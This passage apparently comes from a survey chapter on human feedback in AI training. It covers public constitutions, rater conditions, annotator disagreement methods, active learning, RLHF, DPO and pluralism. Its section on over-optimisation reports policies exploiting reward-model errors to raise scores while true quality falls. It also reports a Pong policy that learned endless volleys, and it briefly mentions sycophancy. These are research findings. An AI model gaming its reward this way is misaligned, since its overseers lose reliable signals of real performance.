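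The experimental model was not the product customers used. However, according to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), the company did add one principle from the public process to Claude's constitution, on respect for people with disabilities.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared people's judgements with rules the company had already written. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to each of between five and twenty prompts. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. That figure depends partly on how the model interpreted the document, and OpenAI noted that the model's earlier training on human preferences had probably affected the result. Researchers and a language model used the disagreements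 to propose changes to the Model Spec, which OpenAI then reviewed internally.

The process produced a revised document but no comparison of models trained with and without the changes. According to LLMBase's news summary *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Participants also supported allowing political content tailored to particular people, which OpenAI rejected, and erotica for consenting adults, which it postponed. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

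Two papers from 2026 develop these methods further. *Beyond Preferences* derives principles from people's reasons and values. It asked 51 people to compare two complete constitutions and another 50 to judge individual principles. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* adjusts a pool of raters to resemble US adults, then tests the trained models against the 75 principles of the 2023 public constitution. The 2023 principles have thus become a benchmark for other researchers, although their only documented effect on a commercial model is the clause on disability.

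Critics object that consultation may not change who holds power. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) points out that the 79-page constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 doesn't mention the public experiment and places the company's instructions above those of its customers. The constitution also doesn't cover some specialised models, and Anthropic has said that models for the US military may have different training. Abiri concludes that the company has been open about its rules but has not gained any democratic authority to set them.

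Abiri's claim that the company ignored the experiment is a little too strong, given the principle on disability. Abiri also treats the 50% overlap as 50% divergence, but an idea that appears in only one constitution need not conflict with the other, and the two models behaved alike on most tests. The central objection still holds, because participants in both projects could advise the company but not bind it. OpenAI defends its refusals by arguing that people who judge one answer at a time can't see risks such as mass political manipulation. That is a sensible reason to overrule a survey, but OpenAI also decided whether the reason was good enough.

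*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) replies in part that written principles are easier to understand than training on a mass of human ratings, so the public has something to debate. Anthropic says that publishing its constitution allows people to give useful feedback. Clear, published principles help people criticise the rules, but they don't oblige the company to respond. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* also raises the concern that principles chosen by a majority govern the model even for users who rejected them. Multiplying support across groups protects a minority that votes as a block, but a principle with 86% support in each group still passes and applies to people who didn't support it.

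*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes to record such disagreement by marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, and to let citizens keep revising the text. The process worked in a simulation even when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, but the simulation assumed that three-quarters of the smaller deliberating body had good intentions. It is unknown whether real deliberators would meet that condition.

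Others want to take the decision away from the companies. Abiri calls for public institutions with authority over the rules, and Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both companies and national governments. However, Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, argues that a US law regulating what AI constitutions contain would conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

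### The pay and conditions of raters

Many people influence models as paid raters, with less say over the rules than consulted citizens have. Ziems and colleagues describe data workers as undervalued and underprotected. Some spend long periods working with disturbing material so that developers can find and remove harmful behaviour. Clients and managers often choose which values the labels should reflect. If the bank tells raters to mark every unusual payment as fraud, their labels reflect that instruction and may reveal little about their own judgement.

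Company documents give few details. In the Claude 3 paper, Anthropic says that outside platforms engage and manage its data workers, who choose between outputs, grade them and try to provoke unsafe behaviour. The passage does not give their pay or hours. Huang and colleagues report that the raters who compared their models lived in the United States and earned at least $15.50 an hour, California's minimum wage at the time. That figure is a lower limit for one project that ended before 2024, and a poor guide to what raters elsewhere earn in 2026.

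Raters' working conditions probably affect the data. A rater paid a fixed sum per item earns more by reading less carefully. If a platform rejects answers that differ from the majority, raters have a reason to guess what others will say, and real disagreement disappears from the labels. These incentives are plausible, but we can't tell from them how large the effect is or whether higher pay alone would remove it.

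The evidence on task design is more direct. In pilot studies, Huang and colleagues had problems with the data from people unfamiliar with generative AI, even after trying to teach them about it. They also made participants vote on 30 statements before adding their own, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. Hitzig and colleagues still had to delete criteria such as "+1" and "I like this", and those participants would not have learned what a usable criterion looks like from being paid more.

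To measure the effect of pay, the bank could randomly assign raters to be paid by the hour or by the item, have both groups label the same old payments, and compare their labels with what the bank later learned from its customers.

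## Collecting labels when people disagree and time is short

Well-paid raters with clear instructions will still disagree about how to label some payments. If the bank takes the majority's answer, it treats every disagreement as a mistake by the minority. Some disagreements are mistakes, but others arise because a payment is hard to classify or because raters disagree about what the system should do.

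### Why raters disagree

Each cause needs its own remedy:

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A tired analyst clicks "genuine" on every payment | Test raters on payments with known answers, and give unreliable raters less weight or none |
| An ambiguous example | A customer's card buys a £900 camera abroad, which fits both a thief and a tourist | Find more information about the payment, or record the uncertainty in the label |
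| A real difference of view | Analysts disagree on whether a payment is fraud if a swindler talked the customer into making it | Decide whose view should apply, or keep the views separate |

A careless rater often contradicts herself when she sees the same payment twice, whereas someone with a different view will probably repeat her answer. Developers can also check for carelessness by inserting items with obvious answers. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, inserted an obvious image after every 20 images in a labelling task and dropped anyone who got fewer than 75% of the obvious ones right. This excluded only 14 of more than 2,500 people, so outright carelessness was rare.

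Mistakes are hard to distinguish from reasonable differences in interpretation. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes VariErr, a dataset designed for this purpose. Four raters judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each answer. They then judged whether each answer made sense given its explanation. If a rater rejects her own answer, it was probably a mistake, and if everyone accepts two different answers, the example is probably ambiguous. But the 500 examples required 7,732 of these second judgements, which is too many per example for most large datasets.

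### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two analysts label the same 100 payments, and each marks 20 as fraud. They agree that 10 are fraud and 70 are genuine, so their raw agreement is 80%. If each had picked 20 payments at random, they would still have agreed on about 68%, with 4% (0.2 × 0.2) marked as fraud by both and 64% (0.8 × 0.8) marked as genuine by both.

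Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *A* is the observed agreement and *C* the agreement expected by chance, then

*κ* = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, calculates chance agreement from all the raters' pooled labels.

Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a comparison. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) compared a language model's judgements of whether chatbot answers were safe with human labels. The two agreed on 91.9% of answers in one dataset and 93.0% in another, but kappa was 0.838 in the first and 0.766 in the second. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 50% in the first dataset and 70% in the second.

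A low kappa doesn't always mean that the raters are poor. Suppose 5% of payments are fraudulent, and two analysts are each right about 90% of both the frauds and the genuine payments. If their errors are independent, they agree 82% of the time, but kappa is only about 0.25. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give a similar example with a kappa of −0.053. They get that figure by using 90% for both agreement and accuracy, but their general point is right. They also note that a high kappa doesn't guarantee correct labels, because raters who make the same mistakes agree with each other. Two raters who always gave the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question would have a kappa of 1.

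### Estimating each rater's errors

When each payment has one right answer, the bank can improve on a majority vote by giving more weight to accurate raters. The difficulty is that it can't measure their accuracy without knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced this problem with errors in patients' medical records, and estimated the answers and the error rates together. For the bank, their method works as follows:

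1. For each payment, take the share of raters who said "fraud" as a first estimate of the probability of fraud.
2. Treat these probabilities as correct. Use them to estimate how common fraud is, how often each rater says "fraud" about fraudulent payments, and how often she says it about genuine ones.
3. Recalculate each payment's probability of fraud. Start with the odds of fraud in general, then multiply by one ratio for each rater: the chance that she would give her answer if the payment were fraudulent, divided by the chance that she would give it if the payment were genuine.
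4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose fraud and no fraud are equally likely before anyone looks at a payment. Two raters who are right 60% of the time say "fraud", and one who is right 90% of the time says "not fraud". The odds of fraud are

(0.6/0.4)² × (0.1/0.9) = 0.25 to 1,

which is a probability of 20%. The majority vote says fraud, but the payment is probably genuine. If only 15% of payments were fraudulent to begin with, as in the review queue at Feedzai's retailer, the probability would fall to about 4%.

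The method estimates separate error rates for fraudulent and genuine payments because some raters favour one answer. If an analyst says "fraud" 90% of the time whether or not the payment is fraudulent, her ratio is always 1 and her answers have no effect. An overly suspicious analyst is still informative if she says "fraud" more often for fraudulent payments than for genuine ones.

Passonneau and Carpenter applied the method to the meanings of 45 words in context, with labels from up to 25 online workers for each example. This cost less than half as much as using trained annotators. For most examples, the method gave one meaning a high probability, even for words on which trained annotators had often disagreed.

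That certainty depends on the method's assumptions, one of which is that raters make errors independently. If the two weaker raters in the fraud example had copied each other, their answers should have counted only once, and the probability of fraud would be 14% instead of 20%. The basic method also assumes that a rater is as accurate on difficult payments as on easy ones. When a payment misleads all the raters in the same way, the method can assign a very high probability to the wrong answer.

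The method fails more fundamentally when people disagree over values, because it assumes that every payment has one true label. In the case of the customer whom a swindler talked into paying, seven analysts call the payment genuine because the customer authorised it, and three call it fraud because the customer was deceived. If the prior odds are even and every analyst is 80% accurate, the method puts the odds that the payment is genuine at (0.8/0.2)⁷⁻³ = 256 to 1, a probability of 99.6%, even though the analysts disagree about policy rather than fact.

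In the next round, the three dissenters appear to have made mistakes, so the method lowers their estimated accuracy and gives them less weight on other payments, including stolen-card cases that they judge well. More raters wouldn't help, because a split of 70 to 30 would produce even greater certainty. The bank has to decide whether such payments count as fraud before it can use the method to look for errors.

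### Keeping the uncertainty in the label

Developers can also keep the disagreement and train on a *soft label*, which gives a probability to each possible answer. If seven of ten analysts say "fraud", the soft label for fraud is 0.7. If the model gives fraud a probability of *p*, the loss is −0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *p* is 0.7. The loss is 0.61 when *p* is 0.70 and 1.39 when *p* is 0.99. With the single label "fraud", the loss at 0.99 would be only 0.01, so training would push the model to be more certain than the analysts were.

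Peterson and colleagues tested soft labels on 10,000 small, blurry photographs of animals and vehicles. They collected 511,400 judgements, about 51 per image, and used the share of votes for each category as the label. They then trained eight kinds of neural network on either these labels or the usual single ones. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on similar images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on less familiar ones, such as zebras that the model had to classify as horses. The models also became much less confident when they were wrong, and only slightly less confident when right.

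The gain in accuracy is small for 51 votes per image, but more reliable confidence scores could matter more to an analyst who uses them to decide which payments to examine. Some of the benefit may also come from softening labels by any method. Peterson and colleagues compared human labels with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels without collecting human votes. Measured against human soft labels, one network's loss was 0.34 after training on human labels and 0.47 after mixup. Measured against the ordinary labels, its losses were 0.21 and 0.20. Compared with mixup, human labels therefore helped the network reproduce people's uncertainty but not predict the standard answer.

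Counting votes can also hide uncertainty. If every analyst is 51% sure that a payment is fraudulent, they all vote "fraud" and the soft label is 1.0. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, therefore asked people for probabilities directly. The 248 participants labelled 1,000 of the same images, most chosen because earlier raters had disagreed. For each image, they gave the most probable category and its probability, could add a second category, and marked any categories they thought impossible.

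Models trained on about six of these answers per image did about as well as models trained on 51 votes. But each answer took 32 seconds and each vote took 1.8, so six answers took 192 seconds per image and 51 votes took 92. The method therefore needed fewer people but about twice as much of their time in total. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage is unclear once time is counted.

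The method makes more sense when few people are qualified to label the data. With only one rater per image, models trained on probabilities performed much better on images altered to cause errors than models trained on single votes. A shorter form might also be enough. Collins and colleagues ignored the probabilities each person had stated and gave equal probability to the two categories that person thought most likely. They estimated that six people would need 77 seconds per image to give these simpler answers, and models trained on them did almost as well. The bank could let its analysts answer "fraud", "genuine" or "could be either" before asking them for percentages.

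### Choosing whose views count

A soft label of 0.7 might mean that the payment is ambiguous or that 30% of the raters object to the policy. It also doesn't show who disagreed. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue that developers should choose explicitly whose views a model follows, because a model trained on majority votes follows the majority by default.

One study used 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people for toxicity from 0 to 4. The 17,280 raters also gave details such as their race, gender and politics. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, the raters disagreed 35.9% of the time. Many of these disagreements concern what people should have to tolerate, so clearer instructions or more careful raters wouldn't remove them.

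Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict how each rater would score a new comment. It combines a language model, which processes the comment, with a recommender system like those that predict which films a person will like. A moderator then specifies the make-up of a jury, for example six women and six men. The program draws many matching juries, averages each jury's predicted scores, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict. The moderator can also specify different juries for different subjects, such as more women for comments about women's issues.

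A standard model's predictions differed from individual raters' scores by 0.90 points on average. The new model reduced this error to 0.81 when it used only the groups a rater belonged to, and to 0.61 when it also used the rater's identity, which let it learn from their earlier ratings. Most of the improvement therefore came from information about the individual. The standard model was particularly poor at predicting Black raters' scores, with an average error of 1.12, compared with 0.65 for the new model using both group and identity.

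In a further study, 18 moderators from sites such as Discord and Reddit designed juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 juries that the researchers could analyse had on average 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original dataset would imply. Using the moderators' juries changed 14% of the model's classifications, which shows that the choice of jury matters. The study doesn't show that the new decisions were better, because the platform had no real members to ask which they preferred.

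The jurors' votes are also predictions of how real people would vote, and those people never see the comment. Whoever chooses the jury still controls the result, and a careless or biased moderator could choose badly. The method therefore helps more to make the choice of jury visible than to make it fair.

### Predicting how individual raters will answer

The LeWiDi ("Learning With Disagreements") competition lets researchers compare such methods on the same data. Fifteen teams took part in 2025, submitting predictions for up to four datasets, which covered sarcasm, irony, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one sentence follows from another. Teams could predict each example's soft label, each rater's answer, or both.

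The winning team found that giving a language model examples of each rater's earlier labels greatly improved its predictions, but adding demographic details made almost no difference. Another team's smaller model did improve when given raters' nationality and ethnicity. Past labels look like the better starting point for a developer who has both kinds of information, which fits Gordon and colleagues' finding that information about the individual added more than group membership did.

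Predicting individual raters' labels remained difficult. On the irony dataset, the winner got about 28.9% of these labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for a program that always guessed the most common answer. No other team did significantly better than that program. The teams were better at predicting the overall split. The three leading teams built their predictions of the split, called soft labels, from predictions for individual raters, so modelling individuals may be useful even when a developer only needs the split.

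Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that every rater in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show whether these systems can predict the views of new people. The bank might learn how its current analysts label payments, but it couldn't assume that the same model would work for a new analyst or for customers who had never labelled anything. Pooling people's judgements also hides minority views when they compare two outputs instead of labelling one.

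### Choosing which examples to label

Collecting several labels for every payment would take too long, so developers often use active learning, in which they retrain the model after each batch of labels and the algorithm chooses which payments people label next.

*Uncertainty sampling* chooses the payments that are hardest for the model to classify, here those with scores closest to 0.5. An analyst would probably confirm a score of 0.98, so her label would not change the model much. But the 50 payments closest to 0.5 might all be similar purchases from the same shop. *Diversity sampling* avoids this by grouping similar payments and choosing examples from different groups. Many systems combine the two methods.

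A score near 0.5 can have different causes. If the model has seen few similar payments, a new label is useful. If analysts disagree about such payments, one more label may add little, and the algorithm could keep sending them cases they can't settle. Uncertainty sampling can also miss confident mistakes. A new type of fraud that scores 0.02 may never reach an analyst, so it helps to include some randomly chosen payments in each batch.

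Active learning also makes the training data unrepresentative. Suppose 1% of all payments are fraudulent, but 40% of those the algorithm selects for labelling are. A model trained on the selected payments will tend to give scores that are too high. If the share of fraud were the only difference, a score of 0.50 would mean about a 1.5% chance of fraud among payments in general. But the algorithm also chose unusual frauds and unusual genuine payments, so correcting for the share of fraud isn't enough.

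For this reason, developers need a separate test set drawn at random from ordinary payments. A model might be right about 70% of borderline payments and 99% of the rest. If 2% of payments are borderline, its overall accuracy is 98.4%, but a test on the selected payments would give a figure nearer 70%. Comparing models on the selected payments would also be unfair, because they are the ones that one model found difficult.

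A random test set requires a lot of labelling when fraud is rare, since 2,000 payments would contain only about 20 frauds. The bank could include more high-scoring payments, as long as it recorded each payment's chance of selection and weighted the results accordingly. A payment with a one-in-ten chance of selection would count ten times as much as one certain to be selected.

### Google's test of a few hundred expert labels

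In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Krause and Chang (2025) report that a few hundred well-chosen expert labels can replace about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. They trained language models to recognise advertisements that break Google's rules, such as clickbait, in repeated rounds:

1. A language model labels a large collection of ads as clickbait or harmless.
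2. Software groups similar ads within each label and looks for places where clickbait and harmless groups overlap.
3. Within each overlap, it finds pairs of very similar ads with different labels and sends them to human experts. If there are too many, it favours pairs that cover more of the collection.
4. The researchers randomly divide the experts' labels into two sets, one for training the model and one for testing it.

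They stopped when the model's agreement with the experts no longer improved. They tested two sizes of model on an easier and a harder task, and compared each with the same model trained on crowd labels. The expert-trained models used about 400 training examples for the easier task and 250 for the harder one. The figures below are kappas, so they show agreement beyond chance:

| Task and model size | Trained on crowd labels | Trained on selected expert labels | Experts with each other |
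|---|---|---|---|
| Easier, 1.8 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Easier, 3.25 billion parameters | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Harder, 1.8 billion parameters | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Harder, 3.25 billion parameters | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The larger model improved considerably on both tasks, though its scores stayed well below the experts' agreement with each other. The smaller model barely improved, but it did as well with less than 1% of the data. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger models in Google's own systems, for which Krause and Chang give no scores.

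The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from active learning, because the two training sets differed in several ways. Experts labelled one set and crowd workers labelled the other, and the crowd's labels agreed with the experts' at a kappa of only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. About 40% of the expert-labelled ads broke the rules, compared with about 5% of the crowd-labelled ads. Krause and Chang don't report a comparison with a few hundred randomly chosen ads labelled by experts, which would have helped to separate the effect of selection from that of better labels.

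The test sets were also small, at about 250 and 150 ads, and came from the same selected pairs as the expert training data. This favours the expert-trained models, because their training examples resembled the test ads. The results also do not show how these models would perform on ordinary ads, of which fewer than 1% are clickbait. For example, a model might catch 80% of clickbait and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ads. In a test set of 1,000 ads with 40% clickbait, it would catch 320 clickbait ads and raise 12 false alarms. Among 10,000 ordinary ads with 1% clickbait, it would catch 80 and raise 198 false alarms.

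## Training on people's comparisons between outputs

An expert can label an advertisement as clickbait or not, but many tasks have no single correct output. Suppose the bank uses a language model to write a short alert for each suspicious payment, explaining to the analyst why it needs review. Thousands of different alerts could be acceptable for the same payment. An analyst who reads two of them can usually say which is more useful, and developers can train a model on such comparisons.

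In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave two reasons for asking people to compare outputs. People can recognise behaviour that they can't demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. People also found it much easier to be consistent when comparing outputs than when scoring them. For example, two analysts may score the same alert 7 and 5 out of 10, even if both would pick it over another alert.

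### From comparisons to a reward model

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The developer starts with a language model that already does the task reasonably well, and samples two outputs for the same request.
2. A rater chooses the better output.
3. After many such choices, the developer trains a *reward model*, which gives each output a score that predicts people's choices.
4. The developer trains the language model, now called the *policy*, to produce outputs with high scores, and adds a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

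The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If outputs A and B have scores *r*_A and *r*_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

*P*(A over B) = exp(*r*_A) / (exp(*r*_A) + exp(*r*_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

If A scores 1.1 more than B, exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, and the predicted preference for A is 1/1.33, or 75%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 1.1 and 0 give the same result as 101.1 and 100.

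To fit the scores, the developer minimises the average of

−log *σ*(*r*_w − *r*_l), where *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)),

and *r*_w and *r*_l are the scores of the preferred and the rejected output. With a gap of 1.1 in A's favour, the loss is 0.29 when a rater chooses A and 1.39 when a rater chooses B. If three-quarters of raters choose A, a gap of 1.1 gives the lowest average loss.

The formula assumes that all outputs lie on a single scale of quality, and that people almost never choose the worse output when the gap is large. Raters make mistakes even on easy comparisons, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time.

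### Training the policy

In the last step, the developer looks for the policy *π* that maximises

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − *β* KL(*π* ‖ *π*_ref),

the average score of the outputs *y* it gives to requests *x*, minus a penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model *π*_ref. It is the average of log(*π*/*π*_ref) over the policy's own outputs. An alert that has become eight times as probable contributes log 8, or about 2.1. The number *β* sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from text that the starting model wrote, and its scores are less reliable for text of a very different kind.

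Developers have usually solved this problem with reinforcement learning. The policy generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. For any reward *r*, the best policy under the penalty is

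*π*(*y*|*x*) = *π*_ref(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*) / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives *r* = *β* log(*π*/*π*_ref) + *β* log *Z*. Both outputs answer the same request, so *Z* cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting what remains into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the objective of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

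−log *σ*( *β* log[*π*(*y*_w)/*π*_ref(*y*_w)] − *β* log[*π*(*y*_l)/*π*_ref(*y*_l)] ).

Before training, the policy equals the starting model, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If *β* is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred alert and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning at summarising, dialogue and controlling sentiment, and it was much simpler to run.

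### From simulated robots to chatbots

The early experiments needed little human time. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, and most comparisons took three to five seconds. The simulated robot learned its backflip from 900 comparisons, made in under an hour.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, which the researchers used for supervised training. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking is efficient because one ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

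Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. The contractors who rated outputs agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by raters whose data they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by other raters, so they generalised to new raters, though these raters worked for the same project. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to a specific group's preferences and not to "human values" in general.

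Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the company's Model Spec, and whether users like them. A program can often check a mathematical answer or run a piece of code, so no rater has to judge it. Ziems and colleagues explain that in Constitutional AI a language model, rather than a rater, compares the outputs. Human comparisons matter most for judging what people like or find useful. OpenAI doesn't give the weight of each signal, so readers can't tell from its account how much of a current chatbot's behaviour comes from human comparisons.

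### What an average preference hides

Suppose 60% of analysts prefer alert A, a single line, and 40% prefer alert B, a full paragraph. The Bradley–Terry model fits a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, in A's favour. A policy that maximises the fitted reward always writes A. The 40% who prefer B never get it, and collecting more comparisons won't help them, because 0.41 is already the correct gap for a 60–40 split. Like a soft label, the gap doesn't show whether the analysts disagree or are all unsure.

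The drift penalty makes this result less extreme. If the starting model writes A and B equally often, the best policy has odds of 1.5^(1/*β*) to 1 in favour of A. With *β* at 1, it writes A 60% of the time. With *β* at 0.1, the odds are 58 to 1, so it writes A 98% of the time.

To find out how much people differ in practice, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. In the opening round of each conversation, up to four models answered the same message, and the participant rated each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

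The ranking of the models depended on who was asking and what they asked about. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell four places among US participants, another fell seven in Asia and a third rose seven in Africa. Some of this is noise, since even samples of 100 people gave unstable rankings. But no model was the first choice of most people in the US sample. The most popular model came top in 45% of the opening rounds it appeared in, compared with the 25% expected from choosing at random among four.

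Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. Models chosen by random groups of 100 white Americans seemed to suit the US sample as a whole better than models chosen by representative groups of 100, but they suited non-white participants worse, which the average alone would not show. PRISM probably overstates disagreement in everyday use, because the researchers asked for conversations about values and controversies as well as ordinary ones. It also left out people who don't speak English.

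Comparisons can't reveal a preference for something that raters never see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the starting model offers four secular replies, raters will choose the best of them, and the data will contain no sign that anyone wanted a religious one.

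Zhang and colleagues tested how common this is with a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers that the researchers had selected to express traditional or secular values, and a concern with security or with self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. But the 21 language models in the study nearly always gave secular and self-expressive answers in English, and by the researchers' measure these matched only 41% of people's preferences. That figure calls for some caution because the main analysis left out every case in which a participant chose an ordinary chatbot answer over the selected ones, and these are the cases in which the usual style satisfied people.

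The proposed remedy is to vary the candidate answers. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. When they told the model to write four answers representing "diverse values", this rose to 60%. They then trained models towards each set of values. Models trained on the usual candidates beat the originals about half the time, no better than chance, while those trained on the varied candidates won around 70–90% of the time. A language model both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the experiment shows that varied candidates made the values learnable, but it doesn't show whether people were happier with the answers.

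The team used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on a single prompt. Varying the candidates costs almost nothing, but careful raters are expensive, and the project paid them between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education.

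Once developers have learned that people differ, they still have to decide what the policy should do about it. Ziems and colleagues describe three approaches, which would work as follows for the bank's alerts:

| Approach | What analysts would get | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Present all reasonable views (Overton pluralism) | One line, followed by a paragraph | Longer outputs, and somebody has to decide which views are reasonable |
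| Reproduce the split in the population (distributional pluralism) | The short alert 60% of the time, the long one 40% | Many people get the wrong version by chance |
| Adapt to the user or group (steerable pluralism) | Each analyst's preferred version | Data about every user, and more computation |

Reproducing the split can satisfy fewer people than always following the majority. If the bank sends alerts at random in a 60–40 ratio, analysts get the version they prefer 52% of the time on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Always sending the short alert would satisfy 60% of them. Reproducing the split makes more sense when the aim is to represent a range of opinion than when each person has to use the answer.

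Adapting to each analyst would satisfy everyone in this example. But a personal reward model needs a lot of data from one person and can fit that person's quirks too closely. Describing the user's demographic group to the model takes less data but risks stereotyping. Ziems and colleagues also describe DITTO, a method that needs fewer than ten examples of a user's own writing. It creates comparisons by treating each example as preferred to whatever the model would have written, so nobody has to compare outputs. On tasks such as writing emails and blog posts, its win rates were on average 19% better than those of ordinary fine-tuning and of putting examples in the prompt. An analyst at the bank could write a few example alerts instead of rating hundreds.

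### Optimising the reward too far

Even if all raters agreed, the reward model would be only a proxy for their judgement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy is optimised too strongly against this proxy. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of the raters. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, optimised policies against the smaller models, and evaluated the results with the gold model.

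As the policy moved away from its starting point, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. This is called *over-optimisation*. Beyond some point, the policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors.

One of their methods was best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

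*R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*),

where *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. If *a* were 1 and *b* were 0.25, the true gain would peak at *d* = 2 and disappear by *d* = 4. For reinforcement learning the formula was *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), which also rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

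Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. The drift penalty stopped the policy earlier but did not raise the gold score for a given amount of drift. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty limits the damage from a poor reward model but does not improve its guidance.

DPO has the same problem, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and similar methods, with a language model's judgments used in place of the true reward. Correcting for the length of answers didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse.

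More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for a simplified setting that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the permitted KL divergence. A developer should therefore let the permitted drift grow in proportion to log *M*. With less drift, some of the comparisons' value goes to waste, and with more, the policy risks over-optimisation. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log *M*, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only about 25%.

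Results from experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons fitted this curve closely, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward models. As in Gao's study, a large reward model replaced human raters. People are less consistent than a fixed model and don't all want the same thing, so the curve for human comparisons could be even flatter.

The timing of the comparisons also matters. When Christiano and colleagues gathered them all at the start of training, the policy for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless volleys. When people kept comparing the policy's latest behaviour, they could correct such habits as they appeared. A bank that trains its alert writer on last year's comparisons takes the same risk, since raters never saw the alerts that the new policy writes.

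### Approval and the GPT-4o update

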